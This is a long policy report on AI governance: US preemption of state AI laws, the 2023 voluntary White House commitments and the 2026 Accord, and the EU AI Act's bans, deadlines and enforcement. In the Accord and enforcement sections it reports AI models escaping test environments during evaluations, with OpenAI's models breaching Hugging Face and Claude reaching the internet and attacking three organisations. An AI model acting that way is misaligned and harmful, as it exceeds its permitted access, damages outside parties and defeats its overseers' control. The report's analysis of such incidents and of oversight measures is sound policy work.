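Bullock identified a weakness in the theory before the FTC proposed it. An untruthful answer need not be deceptive if the company tells customers enough to keep them from being misled, so a company could obey both the state and the FTC by disclosing what it does. Colorado's law also required extensive disclosure and prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful, so it is hard to find a provision that forced any AI system to give a false answer. As far as Bullock could tell, the FTC had never used the deception ban to override a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

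The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that its vagueness would let officials informally pressure AI companies.

Courts have been sceptical of agencies that announce preemption in documents of this kind. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's view, stated in the introduction to a regulation, that its approval of drug labels overrode certain state lawsuits. This was partly because the agency had never asked for comments on that view. The FTC did ask for comments, but a final statement would still be guidance, and Steptoe notes that the agency framed it that way.

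The statement could still affect companies directly, because the FTC can sue businesses under section 5. A developer that adjusts its model to satisfy a state might decide that a federal investigation is a greater risk than state enforcement. A state law could therefore lose some of its effect even if the FTC can't displace it, and developers that adjust their models would have reason to disclose the changes.

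### The case for one standard and the case for the states

The administration's practical argument is that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for start-ups, while the United States is in a race with its adversaries. In a letter published by Evans's office, House Republicans Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy count 145 state AI laws enacted in 2025, almost 50 percent more than in 2024. Masnick, a critic of the order, agrees that a single federal approach would be better.

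The administration also has a constitutional argument. Trump wrote in the order that state laws sometimes regulate beyond state borders. Courts have long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not unduly burden that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. This rule is known as the "dormant" commerce clause, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that some state AI proposals would violate it.

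Bullock doubts the argument. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that state laws generally survive unless they deliberately favour local businesses, which the main AI laws don't do. Opponents of the state laws prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law fails if its burden on commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. But *Pike* concerned an Arizona rule about packing cantaloupes, which the state defended as helping its growers, and the Court distinguished that rule from safety laws. To strike down a state's safety law under *Pike*, a judge would have to decide that it does too little for safety, which is normally a question for legislators. Masnick adds that a federal victory could also bring down state laws on age verification and social media, many of which Republicans support.

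The states' strongest point is that Congress has had the chance to override their AI laws and has declined. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In its March 2026 framework, the White House again asked Congress to override state laws. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state rules on developing AI models, but only for three years, and would have left states free to regulate how people use AI. Key members of both parties attacked it within days.

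The states also have reason to distrust informal promises about which laws are safe. The White House said it wouldn't target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. Section 8 of the order does make an exception for child safety, but as Bullock points out, it limits only what the president's advisers may propose to Congress. It does not apply to the task force or the funding conditions. If officials targeted a child safety law, section 9(c) would prevent the state from relying on the order in court.

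### Testing, export controls and a new name for AI

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework for testing AI models. It requires less of companies than Biden's Order 14110, which used a statute to compel reports. Any pressure to join has to come from outside the order, for example from a company's wish to sell to the government.

The government used a stronger tool that month when it took export-control action over models made by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. The action's legal basis, which in this field determines whether a company has any duty, was disputed. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights was still in the regulations, but if BIS never enforced that rule, as it later stated, the June action rested on some other power. Companies have limited ability to test such questions in court because of the 2018 Act's exemption for export-control decisions.

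On 29 September 2026, the day companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The order didn't change the legal definition of artificial intelligence, because Congress wrote it into a 2020 statute and a president can't amend a statute by order. Existing legal duties therefore covered the same software as before.

The new name does make announcements harder to understand. Most people use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, but an agency may now apply it to a tool that sorts benefit claims. Anyone looking for the rule behind an announcement should also search the Federal Register for "artificial intelligence".

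## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The Biden White House had begun collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023. Neither set of commitments creates a legal duty, but a company can still face legal consequences for breaking a promise if the promise misled customers or investors, or if it later became part of a contract or statute.

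### What the companies promised in 2023

The White House announced the first commitments on 21 July 2023 in a fact sheet, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces. According to the fact sheet's headline, the administration had "secured" voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

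The White House's announcement of the AI companies' commitments was fair about their legal force. Its headline used the word "secured", which sounds as if the government had obtained something it could enforce, but it also included the word "voluntary". Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", according to CoinGeek's *OpenAI, Meta, Google commit to voluntary AI safeguards*. In the full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the administration described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations and wrote that managing the risks would take new laws and enforcement.

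It was less accurate about scope. The fact sheet described several of the eight commitments more broadly than the text did.

| Subject | Fact sheet | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Companies will test their AI systems before release | Applies to major releases of models more powerful than the industry frontier |
| Sharing information about risks | Companies will share it with each other and with governments | Companies will "work toward" sharing it and join a forum that can help |
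| Labelling AI content | Users will know when content is AI-generated | Covers sound and images, not text, and leaves out anything obviously artificial |

A scope clause near the top of the text limited the testing commitment. Any commitment that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and all others then released. The testing commitment therefore covered no publicly available product on the day of the announcement.

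It isn't clear how the clause applies to later models. If "current industry frontier" means the frontier in July 2023, the clause covers most large models released since then. If the frontier moves as new models come out, a company has to test a model only when it surpasses everyone else's, so a developer in second place could keep releasing untested models without breaking its commitment.

For the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the clause to a comparison with the company's own best model, which suits smaller developers better. But other parts of the September text were looser. Companies had to pay attention to dangers such as biological weapons only "where relevant" to the model, and they could limit information sharing to what their contracts allowed. The September announcement listed the promises in almost the same words as the July one,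 so a reader of both would not have noticed any change.

The commitments specified no dates. The companies undertook them "immediately" and intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Nobody was responsible for checking compliance, and the text did not mention any penalty for breaking the commitments.

### How well the companies kept them

The fullest assessment is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to staff who need it, and answered each question for all 16 companies.

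A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had taken the action being scored. Leaks and press reports did not count. The researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. Two of them answered every question separately, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

The two scorers agreed 75.6% of the time, which is modest for yes-or-no questions, since two people guessing would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. For example, it is hard to decide whether a company has kept a promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

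The companies scored an average of 53.3% on the 30 questions. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (both 66.7%). Nvidia scored 50.0%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13.3%.

The results varied even more by subject.

| Commitment | Average score | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
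| Labelling AI-made sound and images | 92% | Companies that make no such models scored full marks |
| Public reports on models | 64% | All 16 companies described what their models can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 got a point for joining one government-run consortium |
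| Safety testing | 35% | Seven companies documented testing by their own staff |
| AI for society's problems | 35% | No company documented efforts to help citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | No company except possibly Palantir met all three criteria |

The average score for protecting model weights is 17% in the study's abstract but 22.9% in its detailed results. The figures differ because Palantir, a data-analysis company, has a zero in the written summary and full marks in the table of scores. Protecting weights ranks last either way, and the overall average changes by less than a percentage point.

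The scores measure public evidence, not conduct. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, included a general promise to publish anything. A company could protect its model weights perfectly and still score zero if it kept its methods secret, which it would have a good security reason to do. The low score for protecting weights may therefore partly reflect secrecy. The low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse, because a reward attracts reports only if people know about it.

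Wang and colleagues were sometimes generous in their scoring too. They gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. They also disagreed with some companies' claims about themselves. Meta, for instance, counted its public documents as information sharing, but the researchers gave points only for sharing that went beyond publication.

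The study also can't show that the commitments changed what companies did. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, and the researchers suspect that the first group's usual practices were already closer to the commitments. That explanation seems right to me only if being "closer" includes having staff to document those practices.

 Large companies publish more about everything, so part of the gap may be a gap in paperwork.

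The evidence is also two years old, and the companies have released several generations of models since then.

### The 2026 Accord

The Accord is one page of text and a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of controls the companies agreed to.

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They should also stop models from hacking into systems.
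- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

The part about hacking followed reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

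| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI) |
| By when | "Immediately", with no dates | No dates at signing |
| Who checks | Nobody | An auditor that each company hires, and its own board |
| What follows a breach | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

The main improvement on 2023 is that someone now checks whether companies keep their commitments. However, the auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers involves making their findings public.

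Trump compared the Accord to a constitution and called it "a form of protection", according to Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026). "Morally binding" is accurate if listeners notice the word "morally", which implies that the Accord isn't legally binding. The comparison with a constitution is less accurate, because courts enforce a constitution above all other laws. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that in the same remarks to reporters, Trump praised the companies' "self-policing", a much better description.

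The press mostly made clear that the commitments were not legally binding. The CBS News headline *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* corrects the president's phrase with the word "voluntary". The signatories and the White House disagreed about how much the companies had done. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

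Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the Accord and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event without signing. Both companies had signed voluntary commitments in 2023.

### What the December deadlines changed

Trump assigned the follow-up to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), Stan reports that the task force's leaders warned companies that slow reporting of incidents "will not be tolerated". They named no penalty, and the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

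On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House published a list of dates. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| By 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

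The dates did not change the Accord's legal force, so a company that misses one owes nothing and has broken no rule. The headline of a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, suggests a government order, but the White House wording quoted in the story is that the companies "agreed", "committed" and, for the board meeting, "will aim to". Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that describes "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord".

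The promise about auditors is also narrower than it sounds. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor before the audit begins. The controls being audited don't have to meet minimum standards until a month later, and the company writes those standards itself. Nobody has set a date for the audit to finish.

Even so, the dates make the commitments easier to check. After 31 December, anyone can ask Nvidia for the name of its auditor, whereas a promise to "work toward" sharing information has no date by which a company has clearly broken it. A company that answers falsely has made a specific factual claim, which most of the legal routes to enforcement require.

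### How a pledge can gain legal force

The most familiar way to enforce a voluntary commitment is through the FTC's ban on deceptive business practices. The agency would have to show that a company made a claim, that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers, and that it mattered to their choices. Publishing a pledge helps to show that the company made a claim. OpenAI, for example, reproduced the July 2023 commitments on its website in *Moving AI governance forward*, so customers could reasonably take them as the company's own claims about its products.

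The FTC's first case against a company usually ends in an order to stop, without a fine. Fines follow if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted an FTC order over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The company, now called Meta, signed the 2023 commitments and the Accord.

Vague promises are hard to enforce this way because the FTC has to prove that a claim was false. A company can also openly withdraw a promise and then stop keeping it. The FTC may not want to sue. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force that oversees the Accord. His role gives the FTC a close view of what the companies do, but a lawsuit would be an admission that the president's agreement had failed. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer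 laws.

Securities law protects investors in much the same way. A company commits fraud if it knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement that would matter to someone buying or selling its shares, even if the statement is not addressed to investors. In 2024 a federal judge let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursue the software company SolarWinds over a statement on its website about its security practices, although the agency dropped the case the following year. Courts usually do not treat general statements of good intentions as fraud, because they assume that no sensible investor relies on them.

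The standard is stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Investors can then sue it over a materially false statement in its registration documents without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Anthropic's prospectus for a share offering leaked in September 2026, according to Basu. If a company described its Accord audits in such a document and the audits had not happened, its moral obligation would have become a legal one, and it could owe investors large damages.

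A government contract makes a promise binding more directly, because the agency writes it in as a term and the company accepts it by signing. If the company breaks the promise, the agency can end the contract or claim damages. If the company knowingly hides an important breach while billing the government, the False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its losses, and a whistleblower can start the case. Press accounts of the Accord and the December statement don't mention any such terms.

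Finally, legislators can copy a pledge into a statute. Part of the 2023 testing commitment became compulsory for a short time when Biden's Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect test results from developers. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, went further by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework. Companies write most of the framework themselves, but the state can penalize them up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. In September 2026 California also became the first state to pass a law on audit standards, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

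In 2024 the FTC acted against DoNotPay over false claims about its "robot lawyer", and the SEC fined two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI. Those cases concerned what a product did, and no prominent case appears to have rested on the 2023 safety commitments to the White House or on the Accord. However, a contract dispute could easily stay private, and the Accord's first deadline had not yet passed in early December 2026.

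### Whether the pledges are worth having

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can make them quickly. DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, explains that binding rules take time and that the commitments provide "some measure of accountability" in the meantime. The White House got seven companies to agree on a list of subjects in July 2023, three months before Biden's order and more than two years before California's law took effect. The commitments also outlasted the order, since nobody undid them when Trump revoked it, as Wang and colleagues note.

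Pledges can also settle what a law should cover before anyone drafts it. In the Accord, the companies accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, so it will be awkward for them to argue later that outside audits are unworkable. Companies can also try different ways of keeping a promise, and legislators can see which ones work.

Critics object that a pledge can take the place of a law. At the signing of the Accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations told The News International that the government seemed to be listening to concerns without giving up its view that regulation holds back innovation. In 2023 the White House had presented voluntary promises as a first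 step towards binding rules, but three years later the federal government responded to a series of hacking incidents with another set of voluntary promises.

A pledge also covers only the companies that choose to sign it, and those companies can influence its contents. Sacks argued that existing law would punish companies that neglected safety, but safety advocates replied that such laws apply only after harm has occurred.

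The 2025 study supports the critics on one point in particular, that companies did best where a promise matched what they already wanted to do, such as describing their models' abilities, and worse where it was costly or hard for outsiders to see. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be specific, fit each company's role, and come with public reports on the company's actions. The Accord and its December dates are more specific than the 2023 text, but they do little about public reporting. The voluntary testing framework that Trump ordered in June 2026 was worse in this respect, since the government had not published it when advocacy groups sent their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) on 9 September.

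Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, welcomed the Accord's outside auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency rather than the company's leaders. The promises would still not be binding, but the agency would know whether the company had kept them.

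## The EU AI Act: reported bans and dates against the law's text

The AI Act is binding, but announcements about it differed from its text, mostly in scope and timing. Officials and reporters described bans without mentioning their exceptions and gave dates that applied to only some of the duties. In 2026, legislators changed the most important dates.

The EU announced three milestones for the Act before any of its requirements applied. Negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023, the European Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

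### Was facial recognition banned?

The idea that the EU had banned live facial recognition goes back to June 2023. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* correctly reported that members had voted for a "full ban" on real-time biometric surveillance, but its headline was wrong because Parliament had only adopted its position for negotiations with the member states. Those negotiations weakened the ban.

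Article 5(1)(h) of the Act forbids police to use "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. Such systems pick people out of a crowd by their faces or other physical traits as they pass. The article allows three uses:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
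- finding a suspect in one of sixteen kinds of serious crime, which include murder, drug trafficking and environmental crime

Police need permission from a court or an independent authority to use live facial recognition in public, although in an emergency they can start first and request it within 24 hours. The country must also have passed a law allowing the practice, and without one the ban is complete. Police who search recorded footage afterwards fall under the rules for high-risk systems. Shops that scan customers' faces to spot known thieves fall mainly under data protection law, and the Act does not apply to systems used only for national security.

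The institutions described the ban fairly. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* says it comes "with narrow exceptions", and Parliament's release on the same deal listed them. "Narrow" understates a list of sixteen crimes, but anyone who read either release to the end knew that police could still use the technology.

### Bans described without their exceptions

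In its release on the March 2024 vote, Parliament wrote that emotion recognition in workplaces and schools would be "forbidden", without mentioning that Article 5(1)(f) allows it for medical or safety reasons. The Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors, then listed it among applications "to be banned outright", which rules out any exception.

Parliament wrote that the ban on biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups by their physical traits) covered systems that use sensitive characteristics, such as race or political beliefs. The summary at the top of CTech's *Why Europe's landmark AI regulations matter* wrongly left out that condition and reported that the rules bar "biometric categorization systems". Reports that the Act bans untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build databases were correct without qualification, because that ban has no exceptions.

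All these bans began to apply on 2 February 2025, but the Act's penalty provisions did not apply until 2 August 2025. For those six months, no authority could fine a company under the Act for breaking the bans.

The Commission overstated the labelling rules in December 2023 when it wrote that "deep fakes and other AI generated content" would have to carry labels. Under Article 50(4), a publisher has to disclose that a text is AI-generated only if the text informs the public on a matter of public interest. Even such a text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Most AI-written text, such as marketing copy and school essays, needs no visible label.

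### "In force", "first" and "will be fined"

The headlines of the European Commission's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024) and JURIST's *EU artificial intelligence act officially enters into force* (2024) were literally true. A regulation enters into force when it becomes law, but people don't have to follow it until it applies. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and no company had to do anything under it that day. The Commission gave the later dates further down in its release, so a reader who thought the duties had already started was misled mostly by the technical term "into force".

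JURIST, a legal news site, also called the Act the world's first legislation on artificial intelligence. The Commission had written "first comprehensive regulation", which is defensible. Without "comprehensive", the claim is false, because China's rules on generative AI services had bound companies since August 2023. EU institutions also dropped the word. The Council announced "the first rules for AI in the world" in its release on the December 2023 deal, and Parliament's March release quoted one of its lead negotiators, Brando Benifei, calling the Act the world's first binding law on AI.

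The Commission also made two mistakes about penalties in its August 2024 release. It wrote that companies that don't comply "will be fined", but the percentages in Article 99 are ceilings, and member states can provide for warnings instead of fines. It also gave the ceiling for supplying incorrect information as 1.5% of turnover, when it is 1%. The higher figure appears in the Commission's release on the December 2023 deal, so officials probably copied it from there after legislators had changed the Act's text.

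### The timetable as enacted and as it stands

Parliament's March 2024 release contained a more consequential error. It stated that companies had 36 months from entry into force to meet the obligations for high-risk systems. The enacted text allowed 36 months only for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys, and 24 months for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education and policing. A company relying on the release to sell software that ranks job applicants would have planned for August 2027, but the legal deadline was August 2026.

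The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), amended the dates, so the company would have been early.

| Duty | Start date as enacted in 2024 | Start date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models released before then | Unchanged |
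| Commission's power to fine those makers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |
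| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Even the last two dates do not apply to every high-risk system, because Article 111 exempts older ones. A high-risk system that is on the market before its start date has to comply only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards. The European Parliament and Council of the EU explain in the introduction to the amending regulation that the date the first unit goes on the market determines whether a system is exempt. Suppose two firms sell the same kind of software for ranking job applicants, one from 30 November 2027 and the other from 3 December. The first can still sell an unchanged product to new customers in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements, while the second must meet them from its first sale. Systems meant for public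 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The 2024 text also contained the exemption, but its cut-off date moved with the deadline. The Omnibus therefore gave companies 16 more months to prepare and 16 more months to launch systems that may never have to comply. Reports that describe the change as a postponement leave out this second effect, which could be the larger one for software that rarely changes. Most AI products change often, though, and someone will eventually have to decide which updates count as significant.

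Reports overstated the delay to watermarking obligations. *AI Act*, the European Parliament's release on the provisional deal of 7 May 2026, announced that the law delayed these obligations until 2 December 2026. *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, repeated this in almost the same words. Under the final text, only systems on the market before 2 August 2026 got the extra four months. A company that launched an image generator on 3 August had to mark its output from the first day.

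The same release advertised a ban on "nudifier" apps, but the law's new ban is broader. It also covers a general image generator if sexual images of real people are a foreseeable result and the maker has no reasonable safeguards to prevent them.

### From "no pause" to a delay

In early July 2025, executives of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main duties for two years. On 4 July, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told reporters that there was no grace period and "no pause", because the deadlines were set in a legal text.

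That was accurate on the day, but it described only the current position. The Commission can propose an amendment to the deadlines, but only Parliament and the Council can pass one. Its assurance could not bind either of them, or the Commission itself a few months later.

The Act relies on harmonised standards, technical documents that turn its general requirements into things an engineer can test, and these were already late when Regnier made his July statement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed it, and later missed a new deadline of August 2025. A month before Regnier's statement, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had told ministers that she would not rule out postponing parts of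 the Act if the standards were late. Someone who knew about the delay would have trusted the July statement less than someone who knew only the headline.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties. They would have started some months after the Commission decided that the standards and guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. Parliament and the Council kept only the two final dates, so companies would not have to wait for a Commission decision to learn their deadline.

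For the next eight months, reports that the EU was delaying its AI rules described only a proposal. Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and the presidents of both signed it on 8 July. (Parliament's research service mistakenly gives 29 May as the date of adoption.) The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk deadline. If the legislators had needed another week, the high-risk duties would have started on the original date, with one harmonised standard still three months from publication and the rest unfinished.

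The legislators attributed the delay to missing standards and to member states' slowness in setting up national authorities. Europe's standards bodies, private associations that had been working at the Commission's request, were responsible for the standards. Companies were therefore at least partly right when they complained in July 2025 that they could not prepare properly, even though the Commission was then telling them to expect no change.

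National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) sensibly warned organisations against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, on euaiact.com, claims that "nothing already in force was rolled back". That is wrong about Article 4, which had applied since February 2025. It required companies to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. Now companies need only take measures to support that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level of it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the whole Act with additions in green and deletions in red, so readers can check such a claim in about a minute.

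The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real", because they mainly gave the EU more time. This is a fair description for hiring or education software, since the requirements will be nearly the same when they take effect. It is less fair for makers of machinery, because legislators moved their AI almost entirely out of the Act and into separate machine safety rules. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so AI used only for convenience or efficiency in a product no longer counts as high-risk unless its failure would endanger someone.

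### The guidelines on prohibited practices

The Commission published its guidelines on the banned practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. Most lawyers consult them first to see whether a product is legal. Like the Commission's other guidelines, they do not bind courts or national authorities.

In the Commission's view, the ban on emotion recognition at work means that a call centre may not use voice analysis to track whether its employees are angry, but may use it on its customers, who are not at work. The Commission also says an employer can't avoid the ban by calling general stress monitoring a safety measure. These readings are sensible, and the wording of the article supports them.

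The Commission also reads the ban as covering only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. On that reading, software that infers employees' moods from the words in their emails would be legal. But Article 5(1)(f) forbids AI systems that "infer emotions" of people at work, and it doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission takes the limit from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", a term the article doesn't use, and from the Act's introduction. I suspect most courts would accept this, because the introduction bases the ban on doubts about reading emotions from people's bodies. But a court could also apply the article as written, which would make the email software illegal.

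If that happened, an employer that had bought such software relying on the guidelines would have been using a prohibited system all along. Its reliance would be a good argument for a small fine or none, but the maximum would still be €35 million or 7% of turnover, the highest in the Act.

### The code of practice

People tend to overestimate the guidelines because they look official, and to underestimate the code of practice for general-purpose models because it is "voluntary".

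The code of practice for general-purpose AI models, like the standards, was late. On the day the Act entered into force, the European Commission (2024) expected to finalise the code by April 2025, but the final version came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last concerns only the most powerful models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

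The code's legal effect comes from two articles of the Act. Under Article 53(4), a company may rely on the code to show that it complies with its duties. Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine. A company that has signed and kept to the code can therefore use it as evidence and argue for a lower fine. Meta has to produce its own evidence, but it broke no rule by refusing to sign.

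Signing the code doesn't guarantee legal compliance, though. According to Parliament's research service, the Commission presents the code as a compliance tool comparable to harmonised standards, but it lacks their most valuable feature. Only a harmonised standard gives a "presumption of conformity", under which the authorities must treat a company that follows the standard as complying with the law unless they can show otherwise. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

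In July 2026 the Omnibus clarified and weakened the code's status by removing the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" through an implementing act. The legislators reasoned that codes have "limited legal effect" and did not need such approval. Older guides to the Act and some online copies of Article 56 still describe this power.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on makers of general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could be fined for breaking them. On 3 August 2026, the European Commission announced the end of that period in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), writing that its AI Office and the national authorities had "started enforcing" the Act the day before, though only their power to enforce it had begun.

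The Commission can now ask a company for documents and information about a model. If these are not enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model itself, including through access to the source code. It can tell the company to fix a problem, and can restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the ceiling is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion and €15 million for one with a turnover of €200 million.

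News reports often call this a power to "inspect" models. The Omnibus did give the AI Office inspection powers in the ordinary sense: officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine its records and question its staff. But those powers concern AI systems, such as a chatbot a company builds on its own model, not the underlying model. For companies that make both, the difference may matter little in practice.

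The first known use of the new powers concerns the incidents that also led to the hacking clause in the White House Accord. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU "is investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) repeated this three days later for The Next Web in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. But in December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

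Asking a company what went wrong is "investigating" in the everyday sense, but opening formal proceedings is a separate step in EU law. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to take that step in December 2026 or January 2027, and as of 6 December it had not announced doing so. No authority appears to have announced a fine against any company under the Act.

The Commission's request for information may have legally required the companies to answer, depending on which power it used. If it asked about their models under Article 91, they had to answer, and a false or incomplete reply could itself bring a fine of up to 3% of turnover. If it sent a "simple request" about their AI systems under the rules added in July, they could decline, but any answer they gave had to be correct. The news reports don't specify which power the Commission used.

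### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), under which the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its maker places it on the market. Legislators included this exemption so that researchers wouldn't need a compliance department to run an experiment. Both sets of incidents happened during tests, and in October lawyers questioned whether the Act applied to them.

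The Commission's side has three possible answers, and they are not equally good.

The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system outside a laboratory to gather data on how it performs. The models broke into real computers, but the companies meant to run simulations, so it would be odd to treat the accident as such a trial.

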